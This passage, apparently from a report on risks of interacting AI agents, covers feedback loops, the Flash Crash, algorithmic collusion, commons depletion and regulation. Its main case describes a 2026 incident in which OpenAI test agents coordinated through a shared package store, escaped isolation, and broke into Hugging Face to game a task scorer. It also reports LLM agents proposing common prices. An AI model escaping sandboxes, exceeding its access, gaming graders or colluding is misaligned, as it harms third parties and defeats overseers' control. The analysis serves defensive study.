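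Using identity providers also makes the system dependent on them. If an order needs all five owners' providers, each works 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will be unavailable about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 44 hours a year. During an outage, the payment agent can refuse all requests, which may leave the retailer without stock, or accept the last permission it received, which recreates the purchase-limit problem. Switching providers may also be difficult because the identity systems that companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell for agents are only partly compatible.

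The delay from fresh checks depends mainly on whether software or a person performs them. South and colleagues describe an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of actions within seconds. If it takes 400 actions and each automatic check lasts a twentieth of a second, the checks add 20 seconds. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than six and a half hours. South and colleagues suggest that the agent request approval for a risky action and continue with other work while it waits. A payment may be able to wait several hours, but if the agent is booking the last truck on Friday, another shipper may take the slot before anyone approves the booking.

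## Feedback between systems that respond to the same signals

Agents can cause a failure together even if each has the right permissions and sends only accurate messages. Suppose the carrier publishes every week how far its bookings were above or below normal. Shippers' agents take a busy week as a sign that freight prices will rise, so they book less for the following week. After a quiet week, they book more. Each decision is sensible, but if enough agents make the same one at once, a busy week leads to an empty one and then to an even busier one. A gate that checks each booking for secrets, hidden instructions and authority would let all of these bookings through.

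### When a small disturbance grows

A simple model shows when this happens. Let *d* be the number of truckloads above normal in one week, with a negative number for a shortfall. Each agent has a response *r* of 0.02, so it books one load fewer than usual after a surplus of 50. With *n* agents, the next week's deviation is

*d*(next week) = −*g* × *d*(this week), where *g* = *n* × *r*

Forty agents give *g* = 0.8, and 60 give *g* = 1.2. The table follows a surplus of 50 loads.

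| Week | 40 agents (*g* = 0.8) | 60 agents (*g* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +50 |
| 1 | −40 | −60 |
| 2 | +32 | +72 |
| 3 | −26 | −86 |
| 4 | +20 | +104 |
| 10 | +5 | +310 |

The swing fades if *g* is below 1, repeats forever if *g* is exactly 1, as with 50 agents, and grows if *g* is above 1. In practice, a growing swing would level off once the trucks were full one week and empty the next. The extra 20 agents are no different from the first 40, so testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem. But the carrier could detect it from its own totals by dividing each swing by the one before to estimate *g*.

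A delay can help or harm. If every agent responds once to each report, but a week late, the swing is multiplied by −*g* every two weeks. The threshold is still 1, but people have twice as long to step in.

Delay is more dangerous if agents keep adjusting their current bookings until the surplus disappears. With fresh reports, such agents multiply the deviation by 1 − *g* each week, so it fades for any *g* below 2. That limit falls to 1 if the reports are one week old and to about 0.62 if they are two weeks old. Forty agents with fresh reports would reduce a surplus of 50 loads to 10 and then to 2. With reports two weeks old, they would keep cutting after the surplus had gone, producing a shortfall of 78 and later a surplus of 108. Letting agents act less often on current information is therefore safer than letting them act often on old information.

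Varied strategies help by lowering the combined response. If 15 of the 60 agents ignore the report, *g* falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If six do the opposite of the rest, it falls to 0.96. Varied timing also helps. If half the agents respond a week later than the others, the two groups' actions partly cancel out and the threshold for *g* rises from 1 to 2, so the swing fades even with 60 agents. Agents built on the same model share errors, and they may also have little of this variety.

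The model describes agents that counter a change. If they instead follow it, for example by selling because a price has fallen, the minus sign disappears and each price move can cause another in the same direction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario of this kind for electricity grids, in which trading agents herd and make prices volatile. The scenario is exploratory, but a real case has already occurred in financial markets.

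### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length.

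| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | With prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Selling by the fund, high-frequency traders and others pushes the E-mini down about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
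| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the fall |

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which described their final trades as a "hot potato" effect, in which they quickly passed the same positions back and forth.

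This mattered because the fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume normally suggests that there are buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. After 27,000 contracts had traded, the program would aim to sell another 2,430, although the high-frequency traders had taken on only about 200.

The fall then spread from the E-mini to individual shares, because traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

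### The dispute over automated trading

The regulators' staff attributed the crash to the large sale in an already nervous market. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the fund had made less than 5% of all sales in the final three and a half minutes and had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The official figures support the claim about timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer. Still, if its 5% figure is right, the steepest part of the fall must have come largely from other traders' reactions.

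Kirilenko and colleagues studied those reactions using records that identified each account. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000, and prices fell much further. But statistically they traded much as they had on the three previous days. Slides for an earlier version of *The Flash Crash* conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

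High-frequency traders could have contributed to the crash without doing anything unusual, because a rule that is harmless in one setting can be harmful in another. In the truck model, for example, no agent changes its rule when the swing starts to grow. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up available orders to slower traders who trade based on an asset's underlying value.

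In 2015 the American government also blamed the crash on spoofing (placing orders without intending to trade) by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because they were far from the market price and orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They couldn't rule it out, since nobody can rerun the day and they had no access to the trading programs' specifications.

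The cause of the recovery is also disputed. CME Group credits the five-second pause, which gave traders time to enter new orders. But Aldrich and colleagues found that some trade reports had been arriving later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking those reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Either the pause or the marking may have ended the crash, or the pause may have made the marking possible.

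### Prices that rise without an agreement

Feedback can also be slow and profitable for the agents' owners. Suppose both suppliers charge $12 for a case that would cost $10 under normal competition. One could gain an extra $1,000 a day by undercutting the other, but would lose $3,000 in the price war that followed. Undercutting pays if the rival takes a week to react, because the supplier first gains $7,000, but not if the rival's agent reacts within an hour, when the gain is only about $42. The price can therefore stay at $12 without the suppliers ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

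Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score *Q* for every possible price in every situation, here defined by recent prices. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it chose:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

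Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes picks another at random.

Two such programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This punishment matters because high prices alone may only mean that a program has learned badly. An earlier experiment had found even higher prices among programs with no memory of past actions, which couldn't have punished a price cut. In Calvano and colleagues' tests, substantial collusion persisted with three or four sellers, though it weakened as their number rose.

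The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, and at one a minute they would take about seven months. Prices began to rise much earlier, but it is unclear how well the result applies to real markets.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the German petrol market changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers changed within four weeks. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers estimated the software's effect using how widely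 each station's brand had adopted it.

Margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. The size of the increase depends on the version of the research:

| Version | Average increase for adopters | Increase where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by Assad and co-authors | 9%, only with local competitors | 28%, two-station markets |
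| Summary in Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* | About 15% | Almost 40%, two- and three-station markets |
| Talk by Ershov, announced by MSI (2024) | Not given | 30%, two- and three-station markets |

The abstract of the published article contains no percentages, so "roughly 30% to 40%" is a fair summary of the later figures for markets where all stations adopted. These are increases in margins, not pump prices. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a 30% increase would add 3 cents to the price.

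Clark and Ershov report that, once all stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it doesn't prove collusion, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same software. If the stations did, its supplier could have coordinated their prices, possibly without any program learning to punish price cuts.

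Language models seem to need far less practice than Q-learning to arrive at high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions had a substantial effect. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models can go further. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to competing agents. Monitoring messages could catch an open proposal like that, but not coordination through prices alone.

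Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities should test pricing programs before use, by simulating a competitor's price cut and checking whether the program punishes it. A marketplace could run the same test on the two sales agents. It could also publish prices less often, which would make undercutting profitable for longer, but buyers would then find it harder to compare offers.

### A shared resource that runs out

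Agents can also use up a resource they all depend on. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test this. In one version, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. The agents can talk between catches.

The five can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, 20% more, the lake falls to 40 and recovers to only 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. That is less than the usual catch of 60 tonnes, so the fishery collapses in the third month.

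Most of the models tested failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important for success. Agents also did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The failures seemed to come largely from the agents' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term.

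Better reasoning alone may not fix this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines a related game in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common benefit. Models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed less than some models without this training. An agent that reasons well may work out that it gains most when the others contribute and it does not.

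A quota doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. The lake's operator could cap the total catch at 50 tonnes. Capping each agent at 10 tonnes is weaker, because a sixth agent would bring the total to 60 and destroy the stock just as quickly. An owner could also start more agents to get more quotas, so the quotas should belong to owners, which requires the lasting identities described earlier.

### Gates on speed and volume

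A gate against feedback has to act on the timing and total of what passes, because nothing is wrong with the individual messages. The table shows four such gates applied to the 60 shippers' agents whose swings grow by 20% a week.

| Gate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Half the agents respond a week later than the others | The swing fades |
| Quota | No agent may depart from its usual bookings by more than half a load | The swing settles at 30 loads in each direction but continues |
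| Band | The carrier refuses bookings more than 20 loads above normal | The surplus stops at 20 loads, but shortfalls still reach 24 |
| Halt | Booking stops until the total is back to normal | The swing stops, but a later disturbance of one load would grow to 50 in about 22 weeks |

Only the staggered delay removes the cause here. The other gates limit the damage while someone changes the agents' rules or reduces their number.

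The carrier could impose all four by itself, because every booking goes through its agent. A marketplace could do the same for prices. In an open environment, where Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents, each owner can slow only its own agent. If one of 60 owners restrains its agent, *g* falls from 1.2 to 1.18, and that owner may lose the best truck slots to the other 59.

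During the Flash Crash, the exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds when it detected that a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then set the new starting price. The halt gave other programs enough time to respond, though it was short by human standards.

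### Limit up-limit down and 24 August 2015

After the crash, CME Group called for common price limits and brief pauses across all American share markets. Limit up-limit down, the rule regulators approved in 2012, combines the two. Each share has a reference price, roughly its average over the previous five minutes, and exchanges refuse trades too far above or below it. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5% either way, so a share averaging $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

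The rule faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after falls in Asia. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a paper by SEC staff, reports 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities, or about 2.7 each. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and should cost about as much as the basket.

Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That became risky when trading in either could halt at any moment, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Some halts also held prices down, because the range of allowed prices was set around a price that was too low, which prevented a quick recovery. Each halt followed the rule, but together the halts weakened the trading between markets that normally corrects prices. The exchanges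 later changed how halted securities reopen.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* also offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in trading between markets contributed to the 2010 crash. A summary by INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged across markets were the first to crash. The operator of a marketplace for agents should therefore consider how a halt affects everyone else. If the operator suspended only the first supplier's agent, every purchasing agent might turn to the second supplier at once and trigger another halt.

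### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

Critics object that trading halts can cause the panic they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt soon has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to support the objection. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On 7 January the index reached the first limit, and after trading resumed it reached the second within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. But the market was already falling on bad news, so it's unclear how much of the selling came from traders rushing to sell before a halt.

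Statistical evidence on price limits and trading pauses is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, where a panic would occur. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that the American pauses introduced after the Flash Crash tended to break price trends and help the market find a price, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive.

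The magnet effect is therefore a reason to design halts carefully rather than avoid them. China's two limits were close together, so after the first halt, a small further price move was enough to end trading for the day. Agents might make the magnet effect worse, since a program can calculate exactly how near a limit is and act in milliseconds. An operator could slow trading gradually as prices near the limit, so that traders would gain less by acting just before it.

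### Insulating an agent market

A different approach is to limit how far trouble in an agent market can spread. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call a set of linked markets in which agents trade a "sandbox economy". They classify such economies by whether people designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by their permeability, meaning how much events inside and outside affect each other. They expect the present course to lead to a large, permeable agent economy that nobody planned, where a flash crash could spread to the human economy.

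They propose choosing the permeability deliberately. One method is to give agents a separate currency and control what passes between the two economies through rules and some human oversight for exchanging it into ordinary money. Risky sectors might also have to test their agents in a sealed market first, while other sectors could skip this step.

Suppose the retailer's marketplace used such a currency and let each owner convert at most $5,000 a day. A faulty agent could then drain no more than $5,000 a day from its owner's bank account. But the retailer would need two days to fund its $7,600 order unless it had saved credits. Tomašev and colleagues accept this trade-off, noting that a fully sealed market would be useless.

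Insulating the agents' money also doesn't protect the supply of goods. If the agents' bookings swing out of control, trucks and shelves still end up empty, whatever currency the agents use. A limit on conversion could also have its own magnet effect, if owners rushed to exchange their credits at the first sign of trouble. The proposal therefore seems better suited to computing time or data than to groceries.

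Tomašev and colleagues also note that no single participant controls permeability. If the retailer keeps its agent inside the insulated market while its rivals trade directly for money, the retailer bears the inconvenience and the wider economy is hardly any safer. Insulating the agent market also becomes harder as more business takes place inside it.

### Experiments with agent marketplaces

Early experiments suggest that agent markets may reward speed too much. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses and the businesses' agents replied with offers. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but results worsened sharply as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a good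 offer.

If the purchasing agent had this bias, both suppliers would have a reason to make their agents answer faster, even if that meant less checking. The marketplace could remove the advantage by holding all quotes until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. The delay would do the retailer little harm, since restocking can usually wait a few minutes.

Differences in ability between agents also affect outcomes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. People represented by a stronger model got better deals, and those represented by a weaker one generally didn't notice their disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study that also found an advantage for more capable negotiating agents, and they warn that very frequent negotiation could widen such gaps.

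As a partial remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness was that nobody should prefer another person's share to their own. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, but they acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully with the same money.

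## Channels that nobody planned

A gate can check only the links its owner knows about. Even if the retailer lists every link when it switches on its purchasing agent, the list may be incomplete a week later, because agents and the people who run them create new links during operation.

Agents can easily communicate through a shared store in ways that nobody planned. Suppose all five agents may read and write one delivery record with a remarks field. The second supplier's sales agent writes "Need a truck on Friday, will pay extra" in that field. The first supplier's agent reads this and books Friday's last truck. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and the gates on their messages had nothing to check because neither sent a message. The shared record opens all 20 possible one-way links between the agents at once, including the two between the suppliers, who otherwise exchange no messages.

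A counterparty can also offer a new connection. The booking agent might tell the purchasing agent that live tracking is now available at another address. If the purchasing agent connects, the retailer has a link without a gate, perhaps to a company it has never heard of.

Test environments create links to outside systems when somebody leaves them connected to the internet. Suppose the retailer tests a new purchasing agent against simulated suppliers, on a server that can still reach the web to download updates. The agent may find a real supplier and place a real order, even though the retailer has told it that everything is a simulation.

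### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

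The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can use a particular flaw to break into a program. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and put each agent in a separate closed environment. But the agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use the same internal package store.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent can't find a file and leaves a note in the store asking for it. Other agents discover such notes and add their own |
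| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices both the notes and the internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents takes the store down. Responders find that agents have gained administrator rights, and they rebuild the store |
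| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Within about a day, agents have reached the internet again and started a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials |
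| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board, but those that found it quickly became involved. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

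OpenAI meant these agents to have no links with one another. One store shared by 1,200 agents made 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 one-way links possible. The agents didn't have to break in to use the first board, because they wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw the notes 46 days before the break-in, and responders saw them again on 27 June. After the outage in July, staff removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. They had treated the episode as a flaw in the store, not as an unplanned link between agents. The alert on 19 July concerned other activity inside OpenAI's systems, so the company discovered its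 part in the attack almost by accident, a week after it ended.

### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, because the flaw an agent has to use can't be used to break into the program. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

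Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Much of the attack was therefore a search for information about this check, which Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI had never included.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how the scorer worked mattered more. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The main motive seemed to be the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. However, the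 researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the agents and did not check its work in detail. The same model powered about 5% of the agents on the board, and an internal research model powered the rest.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

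### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and later removed the store from that research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

Its new rules limit research systems to approved destinations and treat shared services as possible routes out. High-risk tests may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a restricted store of saved web content that some tests need. Monitors now read models' written reasoning during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

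OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Both results come from tests OpenAI itself ran after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

### Tests that reach other companies

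The attack also passed through a test environment unrelated to OpenAI. A customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had put a cybersecurity test online without requiring users to identify themselves. OpenAI's agents took over the test and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal stated that its own platform and isolation had held. That can be true, because the opening was in the customer's test, which was outside Modal's responsibility.

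Anthropic has reported similar incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR describes them as cases in which agents escaped closed test environments to cheat on tasks. The agents in the Hugging Face case had to defeat a barrier, but a misconfigured test may have none at the point where the agent leaves.

Such gaps are likely when a laboratory hires a contractor to run a test. The laboratory may assume that the contractor has closed the network, and the contractor may assume that the model will stay within its instructions. Each can inspect its own side and find nothing wrong. Their agreement should therefore make one party responsible for the connection to the outside, and the laboratory should not start the test until that party has shown that it is closed.

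These cases are probably not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### Gates for links that are not on the list

The basic measure is for the gate to block every connection except those to destinations the owner has approved. When the booking agent offers live tracking at a new address, the purchasing agent can't connect. It can only ask the retailer to add the address, and the retailer can find out who runs the service before deciding. The drawback is that agents will often have to wait for useful connections.

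An agent can reach systems beyond its list of permitted destinations if those destinations connect to others. OpenAI's package store was a permitted destination, and agents reached the internet through it. The owner therefore has to check what each destination can reach, and what those systems can reach in turn. Suppose the purchasing agent may contact only the two sales agents, the payment agent and the delivery record. If the carrier copies the remarks from that record to a page that 200 other shippers can read, the agent can reach those 200 companies through the delivery record.

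Shared stores belong on the list of links for the same reason. If agents only need to read from a store, the owner can deny them write access. This restriction has to cover side effects, since a store may record each request, and an agent can use those records to send messages if other agents can read them. Giving every agent its own copy of the store is safer but requires more storage and maintenance. Several agents must write to the delivery record, so the owners could replace its remarks field with a short list of fixed entries, such as "delayed" and "damaged".

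Owners also need to compare the links they planned with the links that appear in the logs. A link that appears in the logs but not in the plan needs an explanation, and one that appears only in the plan can probably be closed. If the retailer planned for seven message links to and from its purchasing agent and the logs show nine, it has two to investigate.

This comparison misses unplanned use of a planned link unless it also covers the amount and kind of traffic. An agent that installs software should make a limited number of requests and write almost nothing. The part of OpenAI's store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Around 1.2 million were the agents' messages and files, and in a first inspection of the others, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Even a rough estimate of normal traffic would have shown that this traffic was abnormal. This check fits naturally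 into the monitoring of the whole system-of-systems, described earlier.

Finally, someone other than the builder should check the isolation. Builders tend to test the routes they thought of when designing the barrier, so they are likely to miss the unplanned ones. An outside tester could start from the agent's position and try to reach anything that isn't on the list. The tester has to repeat this after each change, because a new shared service can open a route even if nobody touches the barrier.

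OpenAI plans regular tests in which its own models look for weaknesses. These tests may find many flaws, but they are not independent. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the incident. The report by Wijk and colleagues can't serve as a check on the new barriers, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both the safeguards and the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

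These measures work only if someone acts on what they reveal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several signs before the attack. The person who receives an alert about an unplanned link needs the authority to close the link immediately, and should do so by default while it is under review.

### Whether the agents formed a group agent

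Some people see the incident as the first sign of a group of AI agents acting as one. The philosopher Christian List helped develop the idea of group agency, which treats some organisations as agents in their own right. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from October, he says that an agent must have a representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even if it forms patterns that nobody intended.

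The board offers some evidence of group agency. It combined findings from multiple agents, and several agents acted as coordinators and assigned work. When the agent that founded the main board ran low on computing budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Agents also accepted limits from one another. One wanted to email the real owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan.

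Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own attempt at the task but might show the others how the scorer worked. One hesitant agent reasoned that it should "obey collective".

Other interpretations do not require a group agent. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI uses the phrase "agent collective" but traces the behaviour to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using improvised channels. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the case a major warning shot. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

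The shared goal is weak evidence that the agents acted as a group, because they had so much in common from the start. About 95% ran on one model, and most of those on the board seem to have had the same problem, a task they couldn't solve. Seven hundred copies that are each trying to pass a test can look like one agent with a single aim. Even the sacrifices may have been individual calculations, since many volunteers thought they could no longer pass. The coordination was also uneven. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

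Experiments could separate these explanations. The simplest would give the same agents the same tasks and access to the same weaknesses, but no way to communicate. If they attacked outside systems about as often, communication would not be the main cause. Researchers could also keep the board and use only tasks that agents can solve. If the attacks then stopped, badly chosen tasks would explain much of the behaviour, and the agents would seem less likely to have acted as a group with its own goal.

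Neither experiment would show whether a group has a goal beyond those of its members. To test that, researchers would have to make the group's goal conflict with a member's own. They could let an agent nearly finish a task, then have the rest of the group ask it to give up for their benefit. If agents regularly agreed, and agents that heard the same request from a stranger did not, the case for a group goal would be much stronger.

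Researchers could also test whether the goal survives a change of members by removing the coordinators and seeing if others resume the same plan. Something like this happened on 12 July, when the eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack had all stopped running, and activity fell sharply. The fall is poor evidence either way, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

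The evidence so far shows that communication made the agents more capable, since they reused one another's discoveries and credentials, but not that the group wanted anything its members did not. The gates described above would help in either case, but other remedies depend on the cause. If the cause is training and impossible tasks, developers can correct much of it in each model separately. If groups can form goals of their own, an agent that behaves well alone may still join in an attack, so owners would also have to limit how many agents can work together and for how long.

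## What the law requires of connected systems

Owners can choose to install most of the gates described so far, but few laws require them to. The laws that apply to AI agents mostly regulate a model, a system or a company, and leave companies to settle the terms of a connection by contract. Older rules for stock markets and aviation come closer to regulating the connection itself.

| Regime | What it regulates | What it says about connections |
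|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | One AI system with a listed use | The provider has to consider how the system interacts with others |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | One model and its developer | A voluntary code lists collusion and conflict between systems as sources of risk |
| EU product liability law | One product and its components | Courts consider the foreseeable effects of connected products |
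| California's AB 316 | Each defendant in a lawsuit | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | An organisation that deploys agents | Voluntary advice on limiting what agents can reach |
| UK financial regulation | Authorised firms and their senior managers | A firm stays responsible when it uses another company's AI |
| US market access rule | The broker that connects a trader to an exchange | The broker has to check every order before it arrives |
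| International aviation rules | Aircraft, crews and air traffic services | Everyone follows common procedures |

### The AI Act's duties for each system

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents fit this definition. Each of the five agents in the example would probably qualify. The five together fit the Act less well, because it gives its main duties to whoever puts a system on the market, and nobody put the five on the market as a set.

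The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it professionally. If the first supplier bought its sales agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the supplier is the deployer. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, document the design, and make logging and human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs, and assign people to oversee it.

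Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list covers areas such as recruitment, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure. The list does not include buying stock, quoting prices or booking trucks. The booking agent might count as high-risk if it also assigned work to the carrier's drivers, since the list includes workforce management.

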